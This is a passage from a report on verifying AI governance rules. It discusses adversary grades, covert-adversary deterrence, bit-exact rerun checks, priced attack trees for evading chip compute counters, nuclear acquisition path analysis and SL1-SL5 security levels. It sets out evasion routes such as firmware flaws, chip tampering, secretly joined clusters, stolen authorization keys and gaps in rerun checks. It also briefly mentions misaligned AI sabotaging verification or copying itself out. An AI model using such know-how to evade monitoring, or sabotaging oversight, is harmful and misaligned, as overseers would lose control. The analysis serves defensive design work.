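| Company evading a domestic rule | OC2 or OC3 by resources | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Domestic oversight | Commercial tier |
| Well-funded group outside government | OC3 | Depends on how openly it acts | No separate scenario | Non-state tier |
| State cheating in secret | OC4 or OC5 | Covertly adversarial | Treaty verification | Nation-state tier |
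| State breaking the rule openly | OC5 by resources | Openly adversarial | Treaty enforcement | No separate tier |
| Thief from outside | OC1 to OC5 | No separate context | Defensive protection | No separate tier |
| Main omission | The owner as attacker; how many machines it must defeat | People, money and time | Money and time | People, money and time; openness |

The papers agree that a state is the hardest adversary to defend against. CNAS, Petrie and Aarne, and Ansari also agree that the protections on today's commercial chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the chip.

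Sources disagree about whether a state could tamper with chips on a large scale. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and thinks a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger. Petrie and Aarne allow that a state could systematically disable the mechanism on many chips, depending on the equipment available, the success rate and the cost of each modification. The answer depends on how quickly a workstation can successfully modify chips, which neither source estimates. If one workstation could modify a chip per day, 41 workstations would modify about 15,000 chips in a year, and a budget of $67,000 a chip might well cover it. Ansari is right if each chip takes weeks or if most chips don't survive the operation.

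Ansari also wants tampering by a state to leave evidence that inspectors can find. This is a sensible standard for a state that cares about being caught, but the nation-state tier doesn't distinguish such a state from one that has left the treaty.

### What "covert" promises

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptographic research on how parties who distrust each other can compute something together, such as the result of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Cryptographers used to assume one of two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" party follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. A "malicious" party may depart from the procedure in any way. Protecting against malicious parties was possible but usually too slow to be practical.

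In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed an intermediate kind of adversary, one that is willing to cheat, but not if the others will notice. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy. Under their definition, if a party's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least ε·*p*, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor.

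One of their constructions shows where the number comes from. One party prepares several scrambled copies of the program the two will run together. The other party picks all but one at random, opens them to check that they are honest, and uses the one that remains. With ℓ copies, a single crooked copy escapes only if it happens to be the unopened one, which has a probability of 1/ℓ. A second safeguard splits each private input into *m* random pieces. Together they give

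ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

Three copies and three pieces give ε = 50%, and ten of each give about 90%. With three copies, this method sends much less data than a leading method of the time against malicious parties, which sent an amount proportional to a security parameter of at least 680.

Aumann and Lindell's detection probability holds against any attacker, including a reckless one. The attacker's caution matters only when someone argues that this probability is high enough to deter an attempt. A governance paper that assumes a covert adversary therefore claims both that its mechanism detects cheating with some probability and that this probability would deter the prover. The second claim is about the prover's politics and needs its own evidence.

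They also distinguish between definitions in which a detected cheater still learns the other side's secrets and a stricter one in which he learns nothing. They remark that a bank robber is less deterred if he can keep the money when the police catch him. This matters for AI rules because a state that other governments expose after its training run has finished probably keeps the model. The earlier threshold for deterrence, a detection probability above *G*/(*G* + *L*) for a gain *G* and a loss *L*, assumed that a detected cheater forfeits the gain. If he keeps it, the threshold is *G*/*L*. When the loss is four times the gain, the threshold rises only from 20% to 25%. When the loss is a quarter of the gain, it rises from 80% to 400%, so no detector can deter him, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

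Cankaya's system overview uses the harsher version, in which the chance of detection times the harm from exposure must exceed the expected gain. It credits the rule to Aumann and Lindell, although they define only the detection probability and leave others to weigh it against the gain. Cankaya's main argument for designing against covert adversaries is that their risks accumulate. Unlike an open attacker, which can try as often as it likes, a covert one must avoid detection on every attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection, the chance of being detected at least once in 20 attempts is 88%.

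Detection also has to be convincing. A mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and a prover who can blame an accident has less to fear. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on an investigation that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Some cryptographic protocols have a stronger remedy, called covert security with public verifiability. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, whoever detects the cheating also gets a certificate that proves it to outsiders without exposing anyone's private data, and nobody can produce a false certificate against an honest party. An AI treaty would benefit from something similar, because the verifier has to persuade other governments.

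### A covert adversary in use: exact reruns

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies the covert model to an untrusted owner of AI chips. As with the traffic gateway, the verifier reruns some of the declared work, and the owner can blame rounding for any small mismatch. A chip adds many numbers in parallel and rounds after each addition, so the total varies slightly with the order of addition.

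Cankaya found that the differences are almost never random. On Nvidia chips, two runs of a finished model gave identical results, down to the last bit, when these conditions matched:

- the type of chip
- the model and its number format
- the division of the work between chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chip handled together

The exceptions were certain routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware. In one test on a small language model, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

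This takes away the covert owner's excuse. The owner already knows most of the list and has to record only the changing batch size, one whole number per step. Every check then either passes or fails. An operator who secretly adds a request to a batch may also be detected, because a different batch size often changes the rounding of the other requests.

However, batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so an extra request would leave no trace there. The list also omits the deliberate randomness with which a model picks its words, which the parties would have to control separately. The experiments cover only the running of finished models. Training uses more of the routines that add results in arrival order, although Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer repeatable alternatives.

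The checks take little compute because the verifier checks only a sample. Cankaya estimates that catching an owner who misreports 0.1% of records would take about three server processors running continuously, and that a check ten times larger, on much longer texts, would take about 275. Imitating the chips is slow, which multiplies both figures by at least ten. The larger check would reliably catch owners who misreport about 0.01%.

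As with the traffic gateway, a random sample will probably miss an owner who needs only a handful of false records. An overt adversary would refuse to hand over the records. The capability statement for this mechanism therefore has to specify both how much cheating the owner needs and how much it fears exposure.

### Why the statement needs a date

RAND can keep its definition of each grade of attacker for decades, such as OC2's one person with a few weeks and $10,000, but it will have to update its judgment of what that attacker can do. It asked its experts to rate the current feasibility of 38 methods of attack for each grade, which meant feasibility in 2024. The experts rated eight of the methods as beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. RAND built its security levels partly on these ratings, so a rating that goes out of date weakens the level that depends on it.

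Software flaws are the clearest example. RAND distinguishes between attackers who use flaws the maker has already fixed, those who can find new ones, and those with a large supply of new ones. Moving up a group used to require more specialists. In 2026, AI tools find many flaws that once took a specialist to find, so a small team can move up without hiring anyone. A firmware lock that was reasonable protection against an OC3 attacker in 2024 may no longer be enough, even though the attacker's headcount and budget haven't changed.

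Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. But under a governance rule, the chip's owner normally installs the repairs, and an owner who wants to defeat the mechanism has good reason not to. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date. This can address flaws in the firmware, but not in the module's circuits or the cryptography built into them.

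Chips also last a long time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build new security features into all the leading AI chips, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for those chips to displace the older ones at the frontier. Work that started in December 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034, and the chips would stay in service after that. Designers need to describe the attacker of the 2030s, because a description of today's attacker will be out of date before the mechanism is fully in place.

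Scher and Thiergart go furthest in considering how AI could strengthen adversaries. RAND's OC5 is an operation of about 1,000 people, and only a few such operations are possible today. They write that once AI systems are as good as human experts, a top-priority state operation might look more like 100,000 AIs at or above expert level, and operations on the OC5 scale could become far more common. Many of the mechanisms in their catalogue would then probably fail, particularly those in hardware that is slow to replace. Superintelligent systems might even find new ways to make advanced chips, which would get around any monitoring of today's factories. They think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now that would hold against such systems.

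AI systems could also strengthen verification, and the parties can update some mechanisms over time, but a misaligned system might sabotage the verification it was supposed to protect. A designer can reasonably declare superintelligent attackers out of scope. The adversary statement should then give the date of its assumptions and name a development that would invalidate them, such as AI systems that match expert attackers, so that the parties know when to write a new statement.

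## Listing the attacks and costing them with an attack tree

An adversary statement specifies the attacker's budget, and the next task is to work out which attacks that budget covers. An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, branches into the different ways of reaching it, and keeps branching until each step is simple enough to price.

### How the arithmetic works

Schneier's first example was a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly and come back later. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to overhear the owner. The burglar has to listen in and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so those two steps meet at an AND node.

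Once the steps at the bottom of the tree have been priced, the cost of the whole attack can be calculated from them. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, since a sensible attacker will choose that one. An AND node costs the sum of its branches. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) gives an example measured in minutes instead of dollars. A bank robber has to get into the building, either by sneaking in (30 minutes) or by breaking in (5 minutes), and then open the vault (60 minutes). The fastest attack takes 5 + 60 = 65 minutes.

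A tree also shows what a defense is worth. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack then costs only $60,000, presumably to hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

He drew another tree for reading a message encrypted with PGP, an email security program. Users worried about whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The tree made the question look unimportant, because recording the victim's keystrokes was much easier than breaking a key of either length.

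The method has a longer history than Schneier's article suggests. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), the name comes from Salter and colleagues, and Mauw and Oostdijk formalized the idea in 2005. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) builds on that work and treats cost as one of many quantities that an analyst can calculate from the bottom of the tree up, each with its own rule for the two types of node.

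| Question | Rule at an OR node | Rule at an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Take the lowest cost | Add the costs |
| How skilled must the attacker be? | Take the lowest skill | Take the highest skill |
| How long does the fastest attack take, if steps can overlap? | Take the shortest time | Take the longest time |
| How likely is the most promising attack to succeed? | Take the highest probability | Multiply the probabilities |

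Working from the bottom up gives the right answer if the rule for combining steps distributes over the rule for choosing between alternatives. For costs, this means that adding a step's cost to the cheaper of two alternatives must give the same result as adding it to both and then choosing the cheaper. It does, because *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*). Some trees also have nodes whose steps must happen in a fixed order.

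Schneier represented a defense by changing the cost of the attack step it hinders. Later attack-defense trees represent defenses as separate nodes attached to the attacks they make harder. *QuADTool* (2024) describes software for drawing such trees and doing calculations on them.

### A compute counter on 10,000 chips

The following example is invented, including every price. An operator has 10,000 chips, and each has a counter that reports its computation to a regulator. The operator wants to use 10,000 chips for a training run above the legal limit without the regulator finding out. There are four ways to do it:

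- **Software flaw.** The operator exploits a mistake in the counter's firmware so that it counts too little.
- **Physical alteration.** The operator modifies each chip so that its counter is wrong.
- **Joined clusters.** The operator secretly connects groups of chips that the regulator believes are separate, and declares that each group is training its own small model. This is an AND node, because the connection is useless without the false declarations.
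- **Undeclared chips.** The operator buys another 10,000 chips and doesn't tell the regulator about them.

The cost of each branch depends on how many chips the attacker has to defeat:

cost = fixed cost + cost per chip × number of chips

Finding a software flaw is expensive, but using it on one more chip costs almost nothing. Physically altering chips takes less research but more labor. The table gives the cost of each branch in millions of dollars, first without defenses, then with inspections for hidden connections, and finally with both inspections and prompt firmware patching.

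| Branch | Fixed cost | Cost per chip | Cost for 10,000 chips | With inspections | With inspections and patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 5 | $10 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 50.1 |
| Physical alteration | 2 | $2,000 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Joined clusters and false declarations | 3 + 1 | None | 4 | 40 | 40 |
| Undeclared chips | None | $30,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| **Value of the tree** | | | **4** | **5.1** | **22** |

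Without defenses, the tree's value is $4 million, and the cheapest attack doesn't tamper with the counters. Every chip reports its computation correctly, but the regulator draws the wrong conclusion because it doesn't know the chips are working together. A more accurate counter wouldn't help, much as a longer key made no difference to PGP's security.

Inspections make the joined-clusters branch ten times as expensive, but they raise the tree's value only from $4 million to $5.1 million, because the operator switches to the software flaw. Patching the flaw then moves the operator to physical alteration, which costs $22 million. Patching without inspections would have left the value at $4 million. A defense raises the tree's value only if it protects the cheapest branch, and only up to the cost of the next cheapest one.

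So the regulator can also overspend. With patching in place, inspections that raised the cost of the joined-clusters branch to $22 million would have done as much good as inspections that raised it to $40 million. The extra $18 million matters only if a better enclosure makes physical alteration more expensive. Improving the counters, patches or enclosures cannot raise the cost of the cheapest attack above $300 million, because the operator can buy other chips for that price.

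The prices of the defended branches depend on some assumptions. Patching multiplies the fixed cost of the software flaw by ten if the operator has to keep finding new flaws as old ones close, which requires some way of making a reluctant owner install the patches. Inspections expose the operator to a fine but don't make the cables more expensive. If inspectors have a 12% chance of finding the connection and the fine is $300 million, the expected fine is $36 million, which brings the branch to $40 million. An operator that doesn't care about the fine still pays $4 million at most. The other branches would also carry expected fines, which the example leaves out.

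### One chip or a million

Petrie and Aarne observe that a thief may need only one device, while someone evading a licensing rule may need thousands or millions. Under the formula, the number of devices determines which attack is cheaper. On a single chip, the software flaw costs about $5 million and physical alteration about $2 million. On a million chips, the flaw costs $15 million and physical alteration just over $2 billion. The two cost the same at about 1,500 chips, so the designer should worry more about physical alteration below that number and more about software flaws above it.

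A thief's tree also has different branches. Joining clusters or buying undeclared chips doesn't help someone copy a model, so attacks from lists such as RAND's catalogue of ways to steal a model replace those branches. A design that protects both a compute limit and the operator's secrets therefore needs two trees, and an attack cost that looks high enough in one may be far too low in the other.

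The formula also shows why Ansari worries more about a backdoor in a whole production run than about altering chips one by one. The backdoor has a large fixed cost but almost no cost per chip, so it behaves like an unpatchable software flaw.

The number of chips a forbidden run needs is also likely to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so an agreement has to lower its threshold to keep covering them. If the run needs 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, with inspections and patching still in place, physical alteration costs only $4 million. The tree's value then falls from $22 million to $4 million, even though the attacks and defenses are unchanged. At 50 chips, the cheapest attack is buying undeclared chips, for $1.5 million.

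Schneier praised attack trees because an analyst can reuse a finished tree as a branch of a larger one, needing only the value at its top. A single value is enough for a safe, but it would mislead an analyst reusing the tree for a chip enclosure, which might protect ten devices or a million. That analyst needs both the fixed cost and the cost per chip, which is a reason to state the tree's result as a formula.

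### Missing branches

An attack tree contains only the attacks that the people who built it thought of. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) points out that calculating the cheapest attack is useful only if the tree represents the possible attacks adequately. Leaving out an alternative attack can only make the system look safer than it is, since the missing attack might be the cheapest. An attack looks cheaper than it is if the tree omits a necessary step, such as keeping the staff quiet.

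Petrie and Aarne's list of attack types for flexHEG provides a check on the compute-counter tree. They name six:

1. exploiting flaws in firmware
2. exploiting mistakes in how the designers specified the rule, for example so that the device misclassifies a workload
3. physical tampering, for example to reset a counter
4. using backdoors that someone inserted during design or manufacture
5. secretly changing how clusters connect
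6. attacking the infrastructure that authorizes the devices, for example by stealing its keys

The compute-counter tree covers firmware flaws, physical tampering and secret connections, but omits badly specified rules, backdoors and stolen keys. If stealing the keys cost $1.5 million and let the operator reset every counter, the cheapest attack on the defended system would cost $1.5 million instead of $22 million, and the money spent on inspections and patching would have been wasted.

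The check also works in the other direction, since the tree includes undeclared chips and false declarations, which are not among the six types. The omission is reasonable for a list of attacks on a device, because an operator who uses other chips never attacks the device. But it means the list is not a complete account of how a compute limit could fail.

Schneier's remedy is to give the tree to someone else, have them add whatever they can think of, and repeat, possibly over several months. He also suggests using a tree to list a system's security assumptions. The security of PGP, for example, might assume that nobody can bribe its programmers. For a governance mechanism, the trust assumptions should include every branch its designers cut because it seems impossible, and the out-of-scope list should include every branch they decide not to defend against.

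Combined attacks are easy to miss because an OR node can look like a choice of only one branch. Baker and colleagues note that an operator could commit a small violation on declared chips and another on undeclared chips, each too small to count but together amounting to a large one. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole.

### Invented costs

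Most of the prices in a real tree would be guesses. Dang and colleagues call obtaining realistic values a key bottleneck. Statistics on attackers' abilities are hard to get, and the field changes so quickly that data soon go out of date. A result such as $5.1 million can look like a measurement when it is really a sum of guesses.

Ranges are more honest, and the arithmetic barely changes. Suppose that an analyst of the compute counter is willing to say only the following, again with invented numbers:

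| Branch | No defenses ($ million) | With inspections and patching ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 1.1 to 20.1 | 10.1 to 200.1 |
| Physical alteration | 8 to 60 | 8 to 60 |
| Joined clusters and false declarations | 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 |
| Undeclared chips | 250 to 400 | 250 to 400 |
| **Value of the tree** | **1.1 to 8** | **8 to 60** |

The tree's low cost estimate is the smallest of the attacks' low estimates, and its high estimate is the smallest of their high estimates. An operator with $10 million can afford to cheat an undefended counter wherever the true costs fall within these ranges, so that conclusion holds even though the estimates are guesses. With both defenses in place, it is uncertain whether the operator can afford to cheat, and physical alteration is the only attack with a low estimate under $10 million. The analyst should therefore pay for a laboratory trial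 of physical alteration before refining any other estimate. Settling whether undeclared chips cost $250 million or $400 million would not change the answer, because both figures are far above $10 million.

Dang and colleagues go further and give each possible value a confidence between 0 and 1. At an AND node, a total gets the lowest confidence among the estimates that were added to reach it. If several combinations give the same total, it gets the highest of their confidences. *QuADTool* handles uncertain inputs statistically and reports how much uncertainty remains at the top of the tree. Both methods show how much a doubtful input affects the result, but neither can supply a better one.

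Cost estimates need a date for the same reason that an adversary statement does. If AI tools cut the fixed cost of finding a firmware flaw from $5 million to $500,000, the software branch of the undefended tree would cost $600,000 and become the cheapest by a wide margin. Patching that multiplied the fixed cost by ten would then raise the branch's cost to only $5.1 million, well below the $22 million estimated for the defended tree.

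### Branches that are not independent

The bottom-up method assumes that each step appears in only one place in the tree. Suppose joining the clusters and falsifying the declarations both require the help of the same site manager, who wants $800,000, and the price of each step includes that payment. The operator pays the manager once, so the attack costs $3.2 million, but the bottom-up total counts the payment twice and comes to $4 million. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) describes this double counting as a well-known problem. It is dangerous for a defender because it makes the attack look more expensive than it is.

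Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. Governance trees are likely to be small enough for an analyst to list every complete attack and add up the costs of its distinct steps. Some calculations also avoid the problem. For example, the skill an attack requires is the highest skill that any of its steps requires, which is the same whether a shared step is counted once or twice.

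A similar error can occur when combining probabilities. If two checks each have a 50% chance of missing a violation, the chance that both miss it is 25%, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If one corrupt official oversees both, the chance is closer to 50%.

Shared steps can also help the defender. Almost every branch of the compute-counter tree needs several people to keep a secret, so a measure that makes secrecy harder hinders all of those branches at once, instead of pushing the operator from one to the next. Baker and colleagues observe that whistleblower programs apply to every part of verification, unlike most technical mechanisms. But a defense on one branch can make another easier. Patching firmware quickly requires a channel for sending updates to every chip, and whoever steals the key that authorizes those updates gains much more than they would without the channel.

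### How nuclear inspectors map the paths

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working precedent. The IAEA (2014) uses acquisition path analysis, a structured method for mapping every technically plausible route by which a state could obtain nuclear material suitable for a weapon. Suppose a state has a declared plant for converting uranium and a declared research reactor. One path would be to divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret site, irradiate them in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another undeclared facility. The agency then aims to detect each of these four steps. The analysis involves no judgment about whether the state intends to do any of this.

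The IAEA adopted this approach partly because its older rules, the Safeguards Criteria, listed the activities inspectors should carry out at each type of facility without stating the objectives behind them. Inspectors came to concentrate on completing the activities. A regulator who works through a checklist of AI governance mechanisms without knowing which attack each is supposed to stop could easily do the same.

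A path resembles an AND node because the state must complete every step, but each additional step also gives the agency another chance to detect it. The Safeguards Criteria grade detection probabilities as low (20%), medium (50%) or high (90%). If the agency had a low chance of detecting each of four steps, it would still have a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of detecting at least one, again assuming independence. If a single security service hides all four steps equally well, the figure could be much nearer 20%.

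*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (2014), by Listner, Canty and colleagues, turned this into a calculation. It uses a network whose points are forms of nuclear material and whose lines are ways of turning one into another. A line can be diversion from a declared facility, misuse of one, an undeclared import, or work at a clandestine site. If the state has no enrichment plant, the lines for misusing one disappear, but those for building one in secret always remain. Experts grade each line from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The software averages the three grades for each line, adds the averages along each path, and ranks the paths.

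Unlike a simple attack tree, the method keeps every plausible path, not only the shortest, because a less attractive path may become the best choice once inspectors are watching the others. Listner and colleagues then treat inspection as a game. The easiest path has a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, and a path with twice the total weight has a payoff of 0.5. The deterrence threshold is again the gain divided by the gain plus the loss, or *d*/(*d* + *b*), where *d* is the payoff and *b* is the penalty. For *b* = 1, the probability of detection must exceed 50% on the easiest path and 33% on the path twice as hard. The inspectorate can therefore spread its effort so that no path is worth taking. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) tested the procedure on a hypothetical state.

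Nuclear experts also have the problem of invented numbers. Listner and colleagues say that nobody has a sound way of estimating the chance of detecting a secret facility, which could be anywhere in the country. The simplest of their four suggestions is to take the 90% chance of detection that inspectors can achieve at declared sites and scale it down, so that applying half the measures gives 45%. They admit that such a figure would be almost impossible to check, but they want one anyway because the agency has to divide its budget between declared and undeclared sites and should be able to explain how it does so. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods and historical evidence and found that estimates of how long a path would take can be very uncertain and prone to bias.

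The agency has continued to build on the method. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that lets the teams assessing each state apply the same goals for covering paths. The tool sets a detection target for each step, then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to meet it.

This would be harder to copy in AI governance than it looks. Physics limits the ways to make plutonium or enriched uranium, and analysts can start from the IAEA's general model of them. No comparable catalogue exists of ways to make a chip misreport its work, and people keep finding new methods.

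### What AI governance papers have published

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an attack tree with costs for any AI governance mechanism. Petrie and Aarne list their six types and say which ones a company or a state would be likely to use. Ansari lists attacks on off-switches built into chips and matches attacks to three tiers of adversary. A list can show that a designer has thought of stolen keys, but not whether stealing keys is the cheapest attack.

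Baker and colleagues come closer with a tree of what the verifier has to establish. Its two branches are checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones. The first splits into showing that the declarations are accurate and that the declared work is legal, and the second into accounting for known data centers and ruling out hidden ones. These are AND nodes because the verifier has to establish all four claims, but they become OR nodes for a cheater, who only has to defeat one.

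They likewise conclude that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the part where detection is least likely. They acknowledge that this ignores the cost of each violation, which an attack tree would add. A hidden data center might be the hardest violation to detect but also the most expensive, so without cost estimates nobody can tell whether it is the one to worry about.

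Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping the monitoring system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They sort the measures in eight published proposals and conclude that the proposals focus more on the first part than on the other two. Their work also offers a starting point for pricing hidden chips, though they don't estimate attackers' costs.

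A data center with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A center with 100 such chips fits in a shipping container. These figures are for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. With deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also estimate that on the order of a million AI chips may have no traceable owner.

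This makes the $300 million estimate for undeclared chips in the compute-counter tree look doubtful. The estimate is fair for an operator who has to buy 10,000 chips on the open market. But a state that kept back 10,000 chips when it signed the agreement has already paid for them, so it would pay only to hide and run a medium-sized data center. Inspections, patching and better enclosures would not affect that branch.

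Some designers may hesitate to publish a detailed tree because it could guide attackers. Schneier's point about reuse suggests a compromise, since a reader of the larger tree needs only the value at the top of each branch. A treaty's technical body could publish the fixed cost and the cost per chip for broad categories, such as firmware flaws or stolen keys, and share the details only with a small group of cleared experts. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and challenge the published costs, but they would have to rely on those experts to notice a missing branch.

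## Choosing a security level

After estimating the cost of the cheapest attack and the adversary's budget, the designer still has to decide which attackers the mechanism must stop. A treaty needs protection against states, but that protection would be too expensive for a rule aimed at small companies. A security level specifies which attackers the mechanism must stop and what it needs to stop them.

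Everything on the list has to be something that somebody can check. Suppose a company fears that spies inside its network will copy a one-terabyte model, so it caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold it. If the spies can stay hidden for a month, a cap of 3 megabits per second is just low enough to stop them from getting the whole model out. If they can stay hidden for two years, the cap must be about 127 kilobits per second. An engineer can test whether a connection ever exceeds that cap, but can't directly test whether a company is "secure against a state".

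### Grading by attacker or by feature

The Common Criteria, under which governments certify products such as smartcards, grades a product by the attacker it can resist. Evaluators score each possible attack on the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it needs, and on how hard it is to get access to the product. The total determines the "attack potential" required: basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high. A product earns a grade if the evaluators find no workable attack that someone with that grade's attack potential could carry out.

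Access counts toward the score, so the same product can deserve different grades depending on who holds it. Suppose an attack on a chip requires a month (4 points in the scheme's general table), an expert (6), only public documents (0), specialized equipment (4) and access that is difficult to get (10). The attack scores 24, so only an attacker with high potential could carry it out. If the attacker owns the chip, access scores 0, the total falls to 14, and moderate potential is enough.

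FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that encrypt data and store cryptographic keys, grades them by their features. Accredited laboratories do the testing. A Level 2 device must show evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal. At Level 3 it must also erase its secret keys if somebody opens the cover. At Level 4 it must detect intrusion from any direction and cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

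Two laboratories are likely to agree on whether a device has a feature, but the buyer has to work out which attackers the feature would stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies from the most capable states, requires FIPS Level 3 for devices that encrypt traffic between sites. It lists as an open question whether Level 3 is enough against such states. The alternative, equipment certified by the National Security Agency, is available only to the government and its contractors. With attacker-based grades, the buyer doesn't have to work out which attackers a product would stop, but evaluators must judge what attackers can do, and a grade can go out of date while the product stays the same.

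### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft, one for each of its grades of operational capacity. It gave each level a "benchmark", a list of the minimum measures a defender would probably need.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
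| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output, isolated storage, staff integrity tests |
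| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical proofs about key hardware |

Each benchmark includes all the requirements of the ones below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

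To decide which measures belonged at which security level, the researchers started from their catalogue of 38 attack methods. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of AI companies, and scored each method for each grade of attacker from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection.

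The researchers then placed each defense in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for the method that the defense stops. For example, if a method scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, the defenses against it first appear in SL4. The researchers adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly so that if one defense failed, another would remain.

The rule rests on incomplete and partly conflicting expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the published scores are a "center of mass" of their opinions, not averages. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be cut to the low tens, while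 others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024, RAND's researchers judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Sella Nevo, one of those researchers, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposed that the US government build such facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

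### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that brings together AI companies, data center operators and security specialists. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the current path SL5 will probably come too late, after AI systems have begun to automate AI research.

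The draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls have blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose. For example, one NIST control requires entrance vestibules with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses. The overlay requires them at every entrance to and exit from the areas that handle protected information.

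Overlays on the same catalogue can differ greatly in strength. NIST (2026) is drafting one for predictive AI that starts from the controls for moderate-impact systems, whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The SL5 overlay will eventually build on the US Defense Department's requirements for handling secret information.

Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's OC5 adversary, which has expertise years ahead of public knowledge. RAND considered only the theft of weights, but Thiergart and colleagues also cover research, software, training inputs and model outputs, and they want to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft. They mention AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but leave specific defenses against them to later versions.

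In the design, the machines that directly use the most sensitive models are in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defense still runs out of time. This works only if the model is much larger than the output researchers need to take out. The draft doesn't set the limit, which depends on the model's size and how long the defender assumes an attacker can stay.

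Several of the hardest questions are still open. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also say that today's tools can't reliably detect training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. Any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training a single model across several sites. The draft therefore details what SL5 might need, but it doesn't prove that a company can get there.

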